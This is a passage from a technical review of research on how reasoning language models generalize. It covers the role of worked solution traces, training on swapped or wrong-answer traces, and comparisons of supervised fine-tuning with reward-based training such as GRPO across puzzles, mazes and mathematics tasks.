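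In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on arithmetic word problems with written solutions, and controlled how the problems were worded. A program generated a graph showing which quantities depended on which others, then turned it into a story about, for example, animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The same calculation could therefore appear in either story.

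In their main test of transfer between stories, Zhang and colleagues first trained models on problems with 2 to 20 operations in one setting, context A, and only two-operation problems in another, context B. They varied how common the context B problems were. They then trained the models by reinforcement learning on 200,000 problems of 2 to 20 operations, half from each context. A solution counted as correct only if both its steps and its final answer were right.

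When context B made up 0% or 0.1% of the initial training data, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the skill to context B. At 1%, the models improved greatly, even on context B problems with 20 operations. Zhang and colleagues report gains of up to 60% in pass@128, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 128 attempts.

The failure at very low exposure probably occurred because a model must sometimes solve a problem before a reward can reinforce the solution. With no exposure, the model had also never learned the words of the new story, much like the DataAlchemy models faced with unseen letters. A few easy problems could teach those words and let the model apply the longer procedures from context A to the new story.

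The exposure to context B was a small percentage of the initial training data but still a lot of text. The data had 10 billion tokens, so 1% would be about 100 million if the percentage counts tokens. The models also saw context B throughout reinforcement learning, so this experiment does not test them on a completely new context.

Pass@128 is also a much looser measure than the single-answer scores in DataAlchemy. A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. The result shows that the models could find correct solutions in the new setting, but not that they did so reliably.

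### Renamed commands and varied prompts

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) studied whether models follow new instructions for a familiar task in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*. One task was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid. They fine-tuned models on 3,981 examples of a board and the correct next move, with the commands always named up, down, left and right. At test time, the prompt gave the commands new names, such as 1 for up and 2 for down. The boards were just as difficult as before, so the test isolated the change in format.

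These models learned from answers without reasoning traces. Their accuracy with the new names typically rose briefly during training, then fell almost to zero. Early in training, the models usually answered with the names in the prompt, but they soon returned to the original ones.

Lin and colleagues built what they call fake environments to check whether the models had also lost the ability to solve the puzzle. The prompt still told the model to write 1 for up, but the game accepted only the original command, "up". The models succeeded in these games about as often as on the original task. They could still find good moves, and had failed when the game required the new commands only because they kept using the old ones.

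Little in the training data taught them to do otherwise. If the prompt always gives the same name for up, a model that always writes that name produces the same output as one that reads the name from the prompt. A model can ignore that part of the prompt and still fit every training example, much as the DataAlchemy models could fit their data without always reading the second operation.

Lin and colleagues then replaced the four command names with random words in every training example and listed their meanings in the prompt, so a model could no longer succeed by memorizing the names. Accuracy on unseen names rose markedly, while accuracy in the fake environments collapsed because the models followed the prompt. Performance on the original task remained high. Another fix, keeping the fine-tuned model close to its starting point, helped less with new instructions and sometimes slightly reduced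 performance on the original task.

They found a similar pattern in General Points, a card game in which the player combines four numbers to reach 24. The jack, queen and king were always worth 10 in the training prompts, but 5 or 7 in the tests. This changes more than the format, because a hand that makes 24 with a king worth 10 may need a different calculation when the king is worth 5. Still, training with several sets of card values greatly improved accuracy on unseen sets.

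In another version, Lin and colleagues combined varied prompts with reasoning traces. They had a separately trained Qwen3-8B model write 16 solutions to each question and kept only the correct ones as training data. The models trained on this data generalized to new instructions and to harder puzzles, including larger grids, more boxes and hands of five cards. Lin and colleagues credit the varied prompts mainly with the improvement on new instructions and the traces with the improvement on harder puzzles. Training on traces may therefore teach a model how to continue a solution without teaching it to read parts of the question that never changed during training.

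## What the trace must contain for the skill to carry over

The traces in Atom-Task and DataAlchemy both record the current string and the remaining operations. Liang and colleagues tested whether this record matters by removing part of it from the Atom-Task traces. Other researchers have trained models on traces that contain mistakes or belong to a different problem. Some of those models did as well as models trained on correct traces, so a trace may help for reasons that have little to do with what it means to a reader.

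### Restating the remaining operations

The full Atom-Task layout gives the whole state on every line. The reduced layout still gives the current operation and the new string, but replaces the current string and the lists of operations with dots. The dots show how many operations remain, but not which ones.

| Step | Full layout | Reduced layout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [Duplicate, Reverse, Substitute], αβγ → ααββγγ, [Reverse, Substitute] | Duplicate, [..., ..., ...], [...] → ααββγγ, [..., ...] |
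| 2 | [Reverse, Substitute], ααββγγ → γγββαα, [Substitute] | Reverse, [..., ...], [...] → γγββαα, [...] |
| 3 | [Substitute], γγββαα → δδααββ, [ ] | Substitute, [...], [...] → δδααββ, [ ] |

Liang and colleagues compared the layouts on the training sets in which one operation appears only in one-step problems. These are the averages over the five versions of that set:

| Steps in the test | Full layout | Reduced layout | Difference in points |
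|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96.9% | 95.6% | 1.3 |
| 5 | 91.6% | 89.3% | 2.3 |
| 7 | 85.4% | 67.6% | 17.8 |

Most of this drop appears after five steps, the length of the longest training chains. A steady accumulation of mistakes would not produce it, because the models with the reduced layout would solve about 90% of seven-step problems if they kept their error rate per step from three-step problems.

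The reduced layout still gives the model everything it needs, since the question lists every operation and the previous line ends with the current string. But the model has to find its place in the original list. On the sixth line it needs the sixth operation, and no training chain had one. It could look for the operation it just performed and take the next, but longer chains contain more repeated operations, so this search goes wrong more often. In the full layout, the next operation is always at the front of the latest list, so a late step looks like an early one. Inductive scratchpads have the same advantage.

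The reduced layout drops both the current string and the lists, so the experiment cannot show which omission lowered accuracy. Dropping the lists seems the more likely cause, since the string is only a copy of the previous line's result. Scores also varied a lot between runs. For the set without Substitute chains, seven-step accuracy was 60.7%, with a standard deviation of 20 points over three runs.

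Even with the reduced traces, models averaged 89.3% on five-step problems, compared with about 24% for models trained on the same sets without traces. But restating the state in the trace isn't enough. DataAlchemy's traces also give the remaining operation, and its models wrote perfect traces for a new pair of operations, then gave the wrong answer.

### How much to do in one step

Training without traces is the extreme case of a large step, and it led to much lower accuracy on Atom-Task at every length. The experiments did not include intermediate step sizes, such as two operations per line.

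The bound that Liang and colleagues derive contains the number of tokens per step, *k*, which might suggest that short steps are safer. But shorter steps also mean more of them. Suppose a trace has *T* steps and the average loss per token is *e* at every step. The bound becomes

final error ≤ (*Bk* / log 2) × *Te* = *B*(*kT*)*e* / log 2.

Since *kT* is the total length of the trace, cutting the same text into smaller steps changes nothing unless it also lowers *e*. It may well do so, because small steps are easier to learn, but restating the state after each one makes the trace longer. The theory therefore doesn't favour any particular step size.

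### Mistakes in the training steps

Random errors in the training steps did not reduce Atom-Task accuracy on new combinations of operations or on longer chains. Liang and colleagues damaged a step by deleting two of its four parts or replacing them with random symbols. With 20% of the steps damaged, a model trained on three-step problems solved 90.7% of seven-step problems, compared with 88.9% after clean training.

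They also fine-tuned models on 30,000 worked mathematics solutions, about half of which had one step deleted or a number in one step changed. Accuracy on the GSM8K school problems fell from 79.2% to 75.7% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 39.1% to 37.7% for Llama2-7B.

Much of this tolerance probably comes from the damage being random. If 20% of steps are damaged and each damaged step loses two of its four parts, any particular part is intact in 90% of steps. The correct continuation is still by far the most common, and the model has no competing rule to learn from random errors.

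Yao and colleagues found much less tolerance for errors in their two-fact experiments, where a wrong connecting fact in 5% of the traces roughly halved accuracy on reserved facts. Their models started from random weights and trained for much longer, so they had more opportunity to memorize individual errors. The experiments differ in too many other ways to tell whether this caused the difference.

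### Traces that belong to other mazes

A damaged trace still has something to do with its problem. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, removed that connection altogether. They trained models to find a path from a start cell to a goal cell in a 30 × 30 grid with walls. The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells it could examine next and picks the one with the lowest value of

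*f* = *g* + *h*,

where *g* is the number of moves from the start and *h* is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. The trace records every cell that A* adds to the list or examines, so a program can check whether each recorded operation was legal.

Valmeekam and colleagues trained models with about 380 million parameters from random weights. One group trained on 500,000 mazes made by Wilson's algorithm, which produces mazes without loops. Another trained on 500,000 grids in which randomly placed walls filled 30% to 50% of the cells. The tests on unfamiliar types of grid also included loop-free mazes made by Kruskal's algorithm and by depth-first search, and cave-like grids made by a random "drunkard's walk".

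They made the traces irrelevant by shuffling them among the problems. Each example then contained a maze, the record of a search through a different maze, and the correct path for the original one. The table shows how often each model found a legal path to the goal, not necessarily the shortest.

| Training mazes | Traces | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Cave-like | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
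| Wilson | None | 10.0% | 6.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Wilson | Correct | 79.9% | 83.2% | 54.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wilson | Swapped | 83.3% | 85.0% | 52.6% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walls | Correct | 40.8% | 44.6% | 19.9% | 62.1% | 56.2% |
| Random walls | Swapped | 45.8% | 51.0% | 29.0% | 95.4% | 89.1% |

The swapped traces worked about as well as correct ones for models trained on Wilson mazes, and better for models trained on random walls. None of the traces these models wrote was valid for the maze in the question.

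When models trained on correct traces found a correct path, they usually wrote a valid trace too. The Wilson model did so for 92% to 98% of its correct paths on loop-free mazes, and the random-wall model for 81% to 93% across all five tests. The share fell on longer searches. Valmeekam and colleagues trained another model on Wilson mazes whose traces had 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. Within that range, it solved 67.8% of mazes, and 87.9% of its correct paths had valid traces. For searches of 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, it solved 16.2%, and 51.8% of its correct paths had valid traces. One illegal operation makes a whole trace invalid, so some of the invalid traces may have been almost entirely correct.

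Models trained on swapped traces may do better on unfamiliar mazes partly because they reach an answer more often than models trained on correct traces. A model trained on correct traces must first search the new maze, and Valmeekam and colleagues report that many traces reached the 32,000-token limit without producing a solution. A model trained on swapped traces can write its usual kind of trace whatever the maze looks like. For models trained on Wilson mazes, 35.8% of outputs contained malformed text after training on correct traces, compared with 10.1% after training on swapped traces.

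They also mixed correct and swapped traces in a smaller training set of 50,000 mazes. Accuracy fell when they swapped a small share of the traces, then recovered as the share approached 100%. They conclude that consistency matters more than meaning. A mixture is probably difficult because the model has to rely on its trace in some cases and ignore it in others, though it can learn to do either one consistently.

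### Traces that end in wrong answers

Developers who train models on worked solutions usually discard those with wrong answers, but Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) kept them in *Shape of Thought*. They had Gemma-2-27B-IT write 64 solutions to each training problem, then selected one with the right answer and one with a wrong answer, where available. They fine-tuned smaller pretrained models on each kind and on solutions written by people.

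The tests were GSM8K, MATH's competition problems, and Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Countdown has no human-written solutions.

| Model and test | Human-written solutions | Model-written, right answer | Model-written, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K | 29% | 38% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 39% | 58% | 59% |
| Gemma-2-2B, MATH | 17% | 23% | 19% |
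| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 19% | 22% | 23% |
| Gemma-2-2B, Countdown | – | 36% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | – | 38% | 21% |

Each figure is the highest test accuracy reached during training, which overstates how well every method performs. The average over the training run is less favourable to wrong answers in one case. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 15% on MATH when trained on wrong answers and 17% when trained on human-written solutions. On GSM8K, wrong answers keep a large advantage, at 49% compared with 25%. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which already solved 53% of MATH problems before fine-tuning, gained little from any of the mathematics data.

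Chandra and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that models learn more easily from text written by a similar model. At the start of training, Gemma-2-2B had a loss of 0.86 on human-written solutions and about 0.58 on model-written ones, which means the model-written ones were more predictable to it. The human solutions were also paraphrased by Gemma-2-27B-IT without changing their content. Training on these paraphrases raised accuracy on MATH from 17% to 20% for Gemma-2-2B and from 30% to 37% for Gemma-2-9B, which was the 9B model's best result with any of the data.

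The other explanation is that wrong-answer solutions often contain many correct steps. Chandra and colleagues examined ten such solutions by Gemma-2-27B-IT and found only minor problems in six. They also found faulty reasoning in four of ten solutions with right answers.

One experiment tested how much faulty reasoning a model can tolerate by having Gemma-2-27B-IT write solutions that were wrong throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas. Replacing a quarter of the solutions that reached the right answer with these flawed ones lowered Gemma-2-2B's best accuracy on MATH from 23% to 18%. Training only on flawed solutions gave 8%, lower than the 12% the model scored before fine-tuning. Yet the flawed solutions were as predictable to the model as the good ones, with a starting loss of 0.59. So although familiar wording makes a solution easier to learn from, it cannot make up for steps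 that are all wrong.

These tests used new problems from the same collections as the training problems. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, also tested other subjects. They collected 22,222 right-answer and 25,778 wrong-answer solutions to 3,000 mathematics problems and fine-tuned several pretrained models on each set. On five mathematics benchmarks, models trained on wrong-answer solutions were 97.7% as accurate as those trained on right-answer solutions. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 27.4% on tests of general knowledge, science and programming before fine-tuning, 37.3% after training on right-answer solutions and 38.9% after training on wrong-answer solutions.

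The same model also improved from 13.1% to 34.6% on the problems it had trained on, although every solution it had seen for them ended in a wrong answer. It had evidently not just memorized the answers. Yu and colleagues propose that models mainly learn ways of working, such as breaking a problem into parts and continuing a long derivation, and apply them to knowledge they already have. That is plausible for pretrained models, but a model trained from scratch on letter strings has no such knowledge.

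Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning from Mistakes* that adding solutions with wrong answers to the training data, alongside those with right answers, improved results outside the training domain. They attribute this to the valid steps in those solutions and to reduced overfitting. As in the other experiments on wrong answers, each trace still addressed the problem it was paired with.

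### Corrupting the trace and then changing the task

Given these results, a trace could still help in at least three ways. It could provide extra computation, because the model makes another pass through the network for each token. It could be familiar text that the model learns from easily. Or it could store intermediate results that later steps need. These explanations imply different results for a model trained on traces from other problems.

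| How the trace helps | Accuracy on familiar problems | Accuracy on problems with more steps |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computation | Similar to training on correct traces | Similar to training on correct traces |
| Familiar text | Similar, if the traces are equally familiar | Similar, if the traces are equally familiar |
| Stored state | High only on problems short enough to solve without a useful trace | Near the level of guessing |

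Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* on iGSM, a set of artificial word problems. Each problem describes how several quantities depend on one another, and each sentence of the trace computes one quantity from earlier ones. They trained networks with 124 million parameters from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations and tested them on problems with up to 23. Besides swapping traces between problems, they shuffled some tokens within the correct traces.

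| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| 10% shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| 30% shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| From another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |

On the longer problems, the models trained on swapped traces did little better than a model that always answers zero, which would score about 15%. Their 81.7% average on familiar problems comes mostly from short ones. They solved nearly all problems with up to four operations, but only 20% of those with 15. Giving each problem a swapped trace with the right number of operations made no real difference, so the traces did not fail because they were too short. These results fit the stored-state explanation.

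The shuffled traces show that a trace can be invalid and still useful. At the 10% shuffling level, none of the model's traces passed the checking program, but accuracy was as high as with correct traces, even on longer problems. Most of the intermediate values were probably still there for later steps to use. Accuracy fell with heavier shuffling, most of all on the longer problems, probably because those values were harder to find.

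The maze results seem to favour extra computation, but they may differ from the iGSM results because of the form of the answer. A maze answer is a sequence of moves, and each move becomes part of the model's input, so the model can work out its current position from the moves it has already written. An iGSM answer is a single number, so any intermediate results have to be in the trace or inside the network. The shifts also differ, since the unfamiliar mazes changed the layout of the walls, whereas the harder iGSM problems required more dependent steps. Valmeekam and colleagues report the test on longer searches only for correct traces, so it does not show whether swapped traces would have worked there.

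A pretrained model gave different results even on mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with traces written as ordinary sentences.

| Training traces | Wilson | Depth-first | Cave-like | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% | 0.2% |
| Correct | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% | 6.0% |
| Swapped | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% | 0.7% |

They describe these results as largely consistent with those from the smaller models, because training on swapped traces again led to high accuracy. But the model did almost as well or better when trained without traces, so the swapped ones contributed little or nothing. Correct traces led to higher accuracy than swapped ones on every kind of maze, with a 23-point difference on the depth-first mazes. On the cave-like grids, training without traces worked best.

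Researchers have tested the familiar-text account less under distribution shift. Chandra and colleagues measured the benefit of paraphrasing only on the kinds of problem used in training. Yu and colleagues tested models on new subjects, but their wrong-answer traces were familiar in style and probably contained many correct steps, so either property could explain the transfer. Atom-Task would allow a cleaner comparison. An experimenter could train models on correct traces, reworded correct traces, traces from other problems and rows of dots of the same length, then test them all on nine-step chains.

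## Supervised traces compared with reinforcement learning

Most of the models described so far learned by imitating traces they were given. Some researchers report that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful traces, generalizes better. Others find that it rarely enables a model to do anything it couldn't already do.

### How a reward changes the model

Imitation raises the probability of every token in a given trace, even if the model would never have written that trace itself. Reward training can only strengthen traces that the model produces. The algorithm behind most of the results below is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. For each question, the model writes a group of attempts. Attempt *i* earns a reward *r*_i of 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if it is not. GRPO then compares each reward with the others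 in the group:

*A*_i = (*r*_i − group mean) / group standard deviation.

This number is the attempt's advantage. In simplified form, training adjusts the network so as to raise

*A*₁ log P(attempt 1 | question) + *A*₂ log P(attempt 2 | question) + …

Each log P is the same sum over tokens as in imitation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The full algorithm also limits the size of each update and usually penalizes the model for moving far from its starting point.

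With eight attempts per question, the advantages are as follows.

| Correct attempts | Group mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

If every attempt at a question fails, every reward equals the group mean, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question, however close some attempts came. A model that succeeds on 1% of its attempts will fail all eight attempts in a group about 92% of the time, since 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.92.

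DataAlchemy's missing pair, F1 followed by F1, would be hard for GRPO. Models trained without the pair seem to follow a shortcut that gives the right answer on only about one in 17,600 four-letter strings. All eight attempts would fail on nearly every question and would probably all succeed on a string such as ANAN, so the advantages would be zero in both cases. Reward training could make progress only if random sampling sometimes led the model to depart from the shortcut.

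Reinforcement learning avoids one weakness of imitation. The model continues from text it wrote itself, including its mistakes, so it can learn to recover from them if the recovery leads to a correct answer.

### A theoretical limit

Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, derive a limit on what reward training can add. Let *Q* be the probability that the starting model answers a question correctly, and β the strength of the penalty for moving away from that model. The best possible model under this objective answers correctly with probability

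*aQ* / (1 − *Q* + *aQ*), where *a* = e^(1/β).

Training multiplies the odds of success by *a*. If *a* is 20, a success rate of 0.1% rises to 2%, 10% rises to 69%, and 90% rises to 99.4%. The gain in percentage points is largest for questions that the model sometimes solves, and a success rate of zero stays at zero.

Ni and colleagues conclude that GRPO reweights solutions the model already has and cannot discover new ones. They acknowledge that a language model rarely gives any token a probability of exactly zero, but note that the probability of a long correct answer can still be extremely small.

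However, the formula sets almost no practical limit at the penalty used in most of their experiments, where β was 0.005 and *a* is therefore about 7 × 10⁸⁶. Even a success rate of 10⁻⁵⁰ would rise to nearly 100% at the optimum. But training never reaches this optimum unless the model happens to write a correct answer. Their runs had 60 steps with eight attempts per question, or about 31,000 attempts if the batch size of 64 counts questions. A solution with a probability of one in a billion would almost certainly never appear in that many attempts.

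The theorem also treats each question separately, whereas a network uses the same weights for all of them. Success on easy questions can therefore change how a model answers harder ones, and only experiments can show by how much.

### Four shifts in models trained from scratch

Ni and colleagues ran such experiments on short strings, using two operations much like those in DataAlchemy. Traversal replaces each symbol according to a fixed table, and shift moves the first symbol to the end. The main models had about 45 million parameters and trained in three stages. They first learned from 67 million examples, with the shifted kind making up anywhere from none to half of them, depending on the test. They then imitated 2,000 examples of the familiar kind, and finally trained with GRPO on 1,000 examples of either the familiar or the shifted kind.

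| Shift | Familiar problems | Shifted problems | Gain with none in pretraining | Gain with some in pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More steps | 1 and 2 steps | 3 steps | None | 8 to 39 points |
| Fewer steps | 2 and 3 steps | 1 step | 6 points | Up to 36 points |
| Longer strings | 5 and 6 symbols | 7 symbols | None | Up to 21 points |
| Shorter strings | 6 and 7 symbols | 5 symbols | None | None |
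| New symbols | Original set | Replacement set | None | Up to 30 points |
| New combination | Each operation twice | Shift, then traversal | None | Up to 6 points |
| New combination | Each operation twice | Traversal, then shift | None | Up to 10 points |

The gains are in exact match. Ni and colleagues conclude that reward training helps only when the shifted task overlaps with pretraining, and most rows are consistent with this. Some of the zero scores were unavoidable because the replacement symbols had their own substitution table, which could not be inferred from the original symbols. With 30 possible symbols, a random guess at a five-symbol answer would be right about once in 24 million attempts.

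Models failed on new combinations because the second instruction had always matched the first, so they could ignore it. Adding mixed problems to pretraining removed most of the difficulty before reward training began. With 2.5% mixed problems, or about 1.7 million examples, the model already reached 75% exact match.

The shorter strings show that exposure in pretraining is not always enough. The models padded every string to eight places with plus signs, so a five-symbol string needed three plus signs. Even when five-symbol strings made up a third of the pretraining data, the models wrote only two plus signs and scored zero. Fine-tuning may explain this, because its examples had six or seven symbols and never needed more than two plus signs. An otherwise correct answer with a missing plus sign presumably earned no reward, so GRPO had no rewarded answers to reinforce.

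One-step problems are an exception in the other direction, since accuracy on them improved even though pretraining contained none. Ni and colleagues explain that every longer solution contains a one-step solution. The model could already write the correct string and had to learn to stop there. Some of its attempts probably stopped early by chance, and the reward could then make early stopping more common.

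Training on familiar problems sometimes helped with unfamiliar ones. Rewards on two-step problems improved accuracy on three-step problems, while rewards on one-step problems did not. But training on the original symbols made performance on new symbols worse. Replacing a single symbol in an otherwise familiar string was enough to make the models do poorly, with or without GRPO.

These experiments did not try supervised training on the same 1,000 shifted examples in the final stage, so they show where GRPO fails but not whether supervised training would have done better. It probably would have for new symbols, because a worked answer contains the substitutions that the model would otherwise have to guess.

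### Direct comparisons with imitation

The best-known comparison of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) is Chu, Zhai and colleagues' *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), which used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks. In General Points, the card game described earlier, the jack, queen and king counted as 10 in training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In street navigation, the model gave compass directions such as "north" in training and had to use relative ones such as "left" in the test. Other tests changed the city or the colour of the cards.

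Chu and colleagues first trained the model with supervised fine-tuning, then continued with either more supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, using equal amounts of computation. For the reinforcement learning, they used PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO.

| Shifted test | Starting point | More supervised training | Reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game in text, new card values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
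| Card game in images, new card values | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation in text, new directions | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation in images, new directions | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Card game in images, new card colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation in images, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

The navigation scores for new directions count single steps, not complete routes. Every score rose with reinforcement learning and fell with further supervised training. Much of the gap between the two methods comes from the drop in the supervised models' scores. On new card values, reinforcement learning added only 3.5 points in text and 3.0 in images.

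The drop in text navigation from 80.8% to 1.3% looks much like the Sokoban failure that Lin and colleagues largely eliminated by varying the supervised prompts. Varied prompts also helped with new card values. Imitating traces from one fixed prompt is therefore a weak version of supervised training, and the title's claim about "SFT" is broader than the evidence supports.

Reward training in this setup also gave the model repeated chances to revise. After each answer, a checking program added its result to the prompt, and the model tried again. Accuracy on new card values in text rose by 0.48 points with one round of checking, compared with 5.99 points with ten rounds and the same computing budget. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from practice in using feedback.

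Reinforcement learning also needed supervised fine-tuning first. When Chu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model on the text version of the card game, every run failed because the model wrote long, rambling replies from which the program could not extract an answer to reward. Reinforcement learning also failed to restore performance on new rules after too much supervised fine-tuning, because by then the model kept returning to the training rule.

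*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison on longer problems. The tasks involve data structures, which are ways of organizing information in a computer, such as an array (an ordered list). If positions are counted from zero, inserting 4 at position 2 of the array [1, 2, 3] gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. Deleting position 0 then gives [2, 4, 3], and inserting 5 at position 1 gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

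To create traces for supervised training, He and colleagues wrote a template for each operation and had a program fill in the values, so each trace included the updated structure after every step. The supervised model did well on problems of the trained size but deteriorated sharply on larger ones. The model trained with GRPO deteriorated less.

The traces already restated the state, so the supervised model's failure cannot be due to a missing record of it, but the traces' uniform wording might be a cause. The GRPO model was not held to a set format and could check its own work. In preliminary tests, He and colleagues found that forcing models to report intermediate results in a set format lowered accuracy. Training on supervised traces can still work on longer problems, as Atom-Task and the Turing Programs showed. A fairer comparison would include supervised training on correct solutions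 in the model's own words.

Changing the supervised data may also narrow the gap in other settings. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering this data for models that process both images and text. It also cites evidence that small models trained on a stronger model's solutions can reason better than models trained with rewards, though it cautions that supervised training may still generalize less well.

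### Learning to combine operations

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that rewards can teach a model to combine operations it has learned separately. They first taught a model individual string functions by next-token training. Rewarding the model on single functions improved its performance on them but did not teach it to combine them. Rewarding it on simple compositions did, and the skill extended to unseen combinations and to chains of more than two functions, longer than any in its training.

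The skill transferred to a different task, provided the model already knew that task's individual operations. Yuan and colleagues report that next-token training on the same data had none of these effects. Imitation does not always fail this way, since Ramesh and colleagues' small models learned thousands of new compositions from supervised traces. The form of the traces or the variety of the combinations may explain the difference.

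He and colleagues also found that training on single operations helped little with sequences of operations, but training on sequences improved performance on both. They used GRPO to train one version of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single operations and another on sequences. The training problems had sizes of 5 to 10, and the tests went up to 30. For sequences, size meant both the number of items at the start and the number of operations.

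The difference was greatest for segment trees, which split a list repeatedly, solve each part and merge the results. The model has to retrieve results from separate branches, not just continue from the latest one. After training on the individual operations, it performed them almost perfectly, but its accuracy on whole trees soon fell to nearly zero as size increased. Training on whole trees worked much better, though accuracy still dropped sharply with size.

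He and colleagues explain the asymmetry with a bound:

chance of failing a sequence ≤ *C* × error rate on single operations.

Here *C* compares how often each situation arises in a sequence with how common it was in the single-operation training data. If a situation arises once in every two sequences but made up only 1% of the training data, *C* is at least 0.5/0.01 = 50. A 1% error rate on single operations then guarantees, at best, that the failure rate is no higher than 50%. If a situation never appeared in training, there is no guarantee. Conversely, a model that completes whole sequences must usually get the opening operation right, so it must be accurate on single operations of that kind.

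Composed problems also help pretrained models on mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins two existing problems so that the answer to one becomes part of the other. The table gives accuracy on chains of three problems, averaged over eight attempts.

| Model size | Rewards on original problems | Rewards on two-problem chains |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
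| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

All four models could already solve many of these chains, so the gains do not show that rewards can create the ability from nothing.

*Select and Improve* (2026) tests that more directly and reports that its results conflict with those of Yuan and colleagues. Its problems chain together calculations in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts worked well if the model had previously imitated some two-part examples. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could do the individual calculations.

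The two findings may be compatible, because their reward training started at different levels of difficulty. Suppose a model passes a result correctly from one part to the next 10% of the time. It will solve a two-part problem on about 10% of attempts, which gives GRPO plenty of successes to reinforce. A five-part problem has four links, so the success rate is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%, and almost every group of attempts will contain no successes. Neither team has tested this possible explanation by varying the length of the chains at the start of reward training.

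The arrangement of the steps matters as well as their number. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied the number game Countdown and classified each solution by the structure of its expression. For example, (*a* + *b*) × (*c* − *d*) is balanced between two small calculations, while *a* − (*b* × (*c* + *d*)) is nested on the right.

Models trained only with rewards generalized to larger sets of numbers and to unseen structures. They mastered shallow, balanced expressions before deep, unbalanced ones, and right-nested expressions remained fragile even at the same depth. Park and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should distinguish learning to combine skills from handling greater length.

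### Problems that need a new method

Reward training on sequences also helped when He and colleagues changed the structure of the data but not the operations. In separate tests, they varied the balance of binary search trees, which store smaller values on the left and larger ones on the right, and the number of connections in a graph. The trained model beat the original in every case, though by less on lopsided trees and sparse graphs.

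Gains were smaller when the test required a skill that the training had not included. A model trained on ordinary search trees improved only slightly on a two-dimensional version, in which it also had to split points along a chosen dimension. Training directly on the new task worked much better. Gains were also modest when the problem was written as a story about clinic appointments or space travel and the model had to identify the underlying data structure.

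Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the same boundary with mathematics problems in *OMEGA*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 problems at a time, then tested it on harder versions of those problems, problems that combined skills, and problems that required a different strategy.

Reinforcement learning on easy problems often improved accuracy on somewhat harder ones. On logic puzzles, accuracy started at about 30%, then rose by 61 points at the trained difficulty and by 53 points at a higher difficulty. On geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. Accuracy at finding greatest common divisors hardly improved. Training on levels 1 and 2 raised accuracy on level 3 from 6% to 10%, and accuracy on level 5 stayed at 3% even after training on levels 1 to 4.

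Combining skills was harder still. Training on each skill separately often raised accuracy on that skill above 69%, but accuracy on most combinations rose little or not at all. In one case, a model trained to find the greatest common divisor of integers and the roots of polynomials did not improve at finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.

That test asks for more than carrying out two known procedures in turn. One of the published examples is

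*x*⁵ + *x*³ − *x*² − 1 = (*x*² + 1)(*x*³ − 1)

*x*⁴ − 3*x*² − 4 = (*x*² + 1)(*x*² − 4).

The common divisor is *x*² + 1, which has no real roots. A model that found the real roots of each polynomial, as in the example training problem, would get 1 for one polynomial and ±2 for the other, so it would find no common factor. Sun and colleagues chose combinations that cannot be solved by applying each skill in sequence, so their negative result doesn't contradict the successes with chained string functions.

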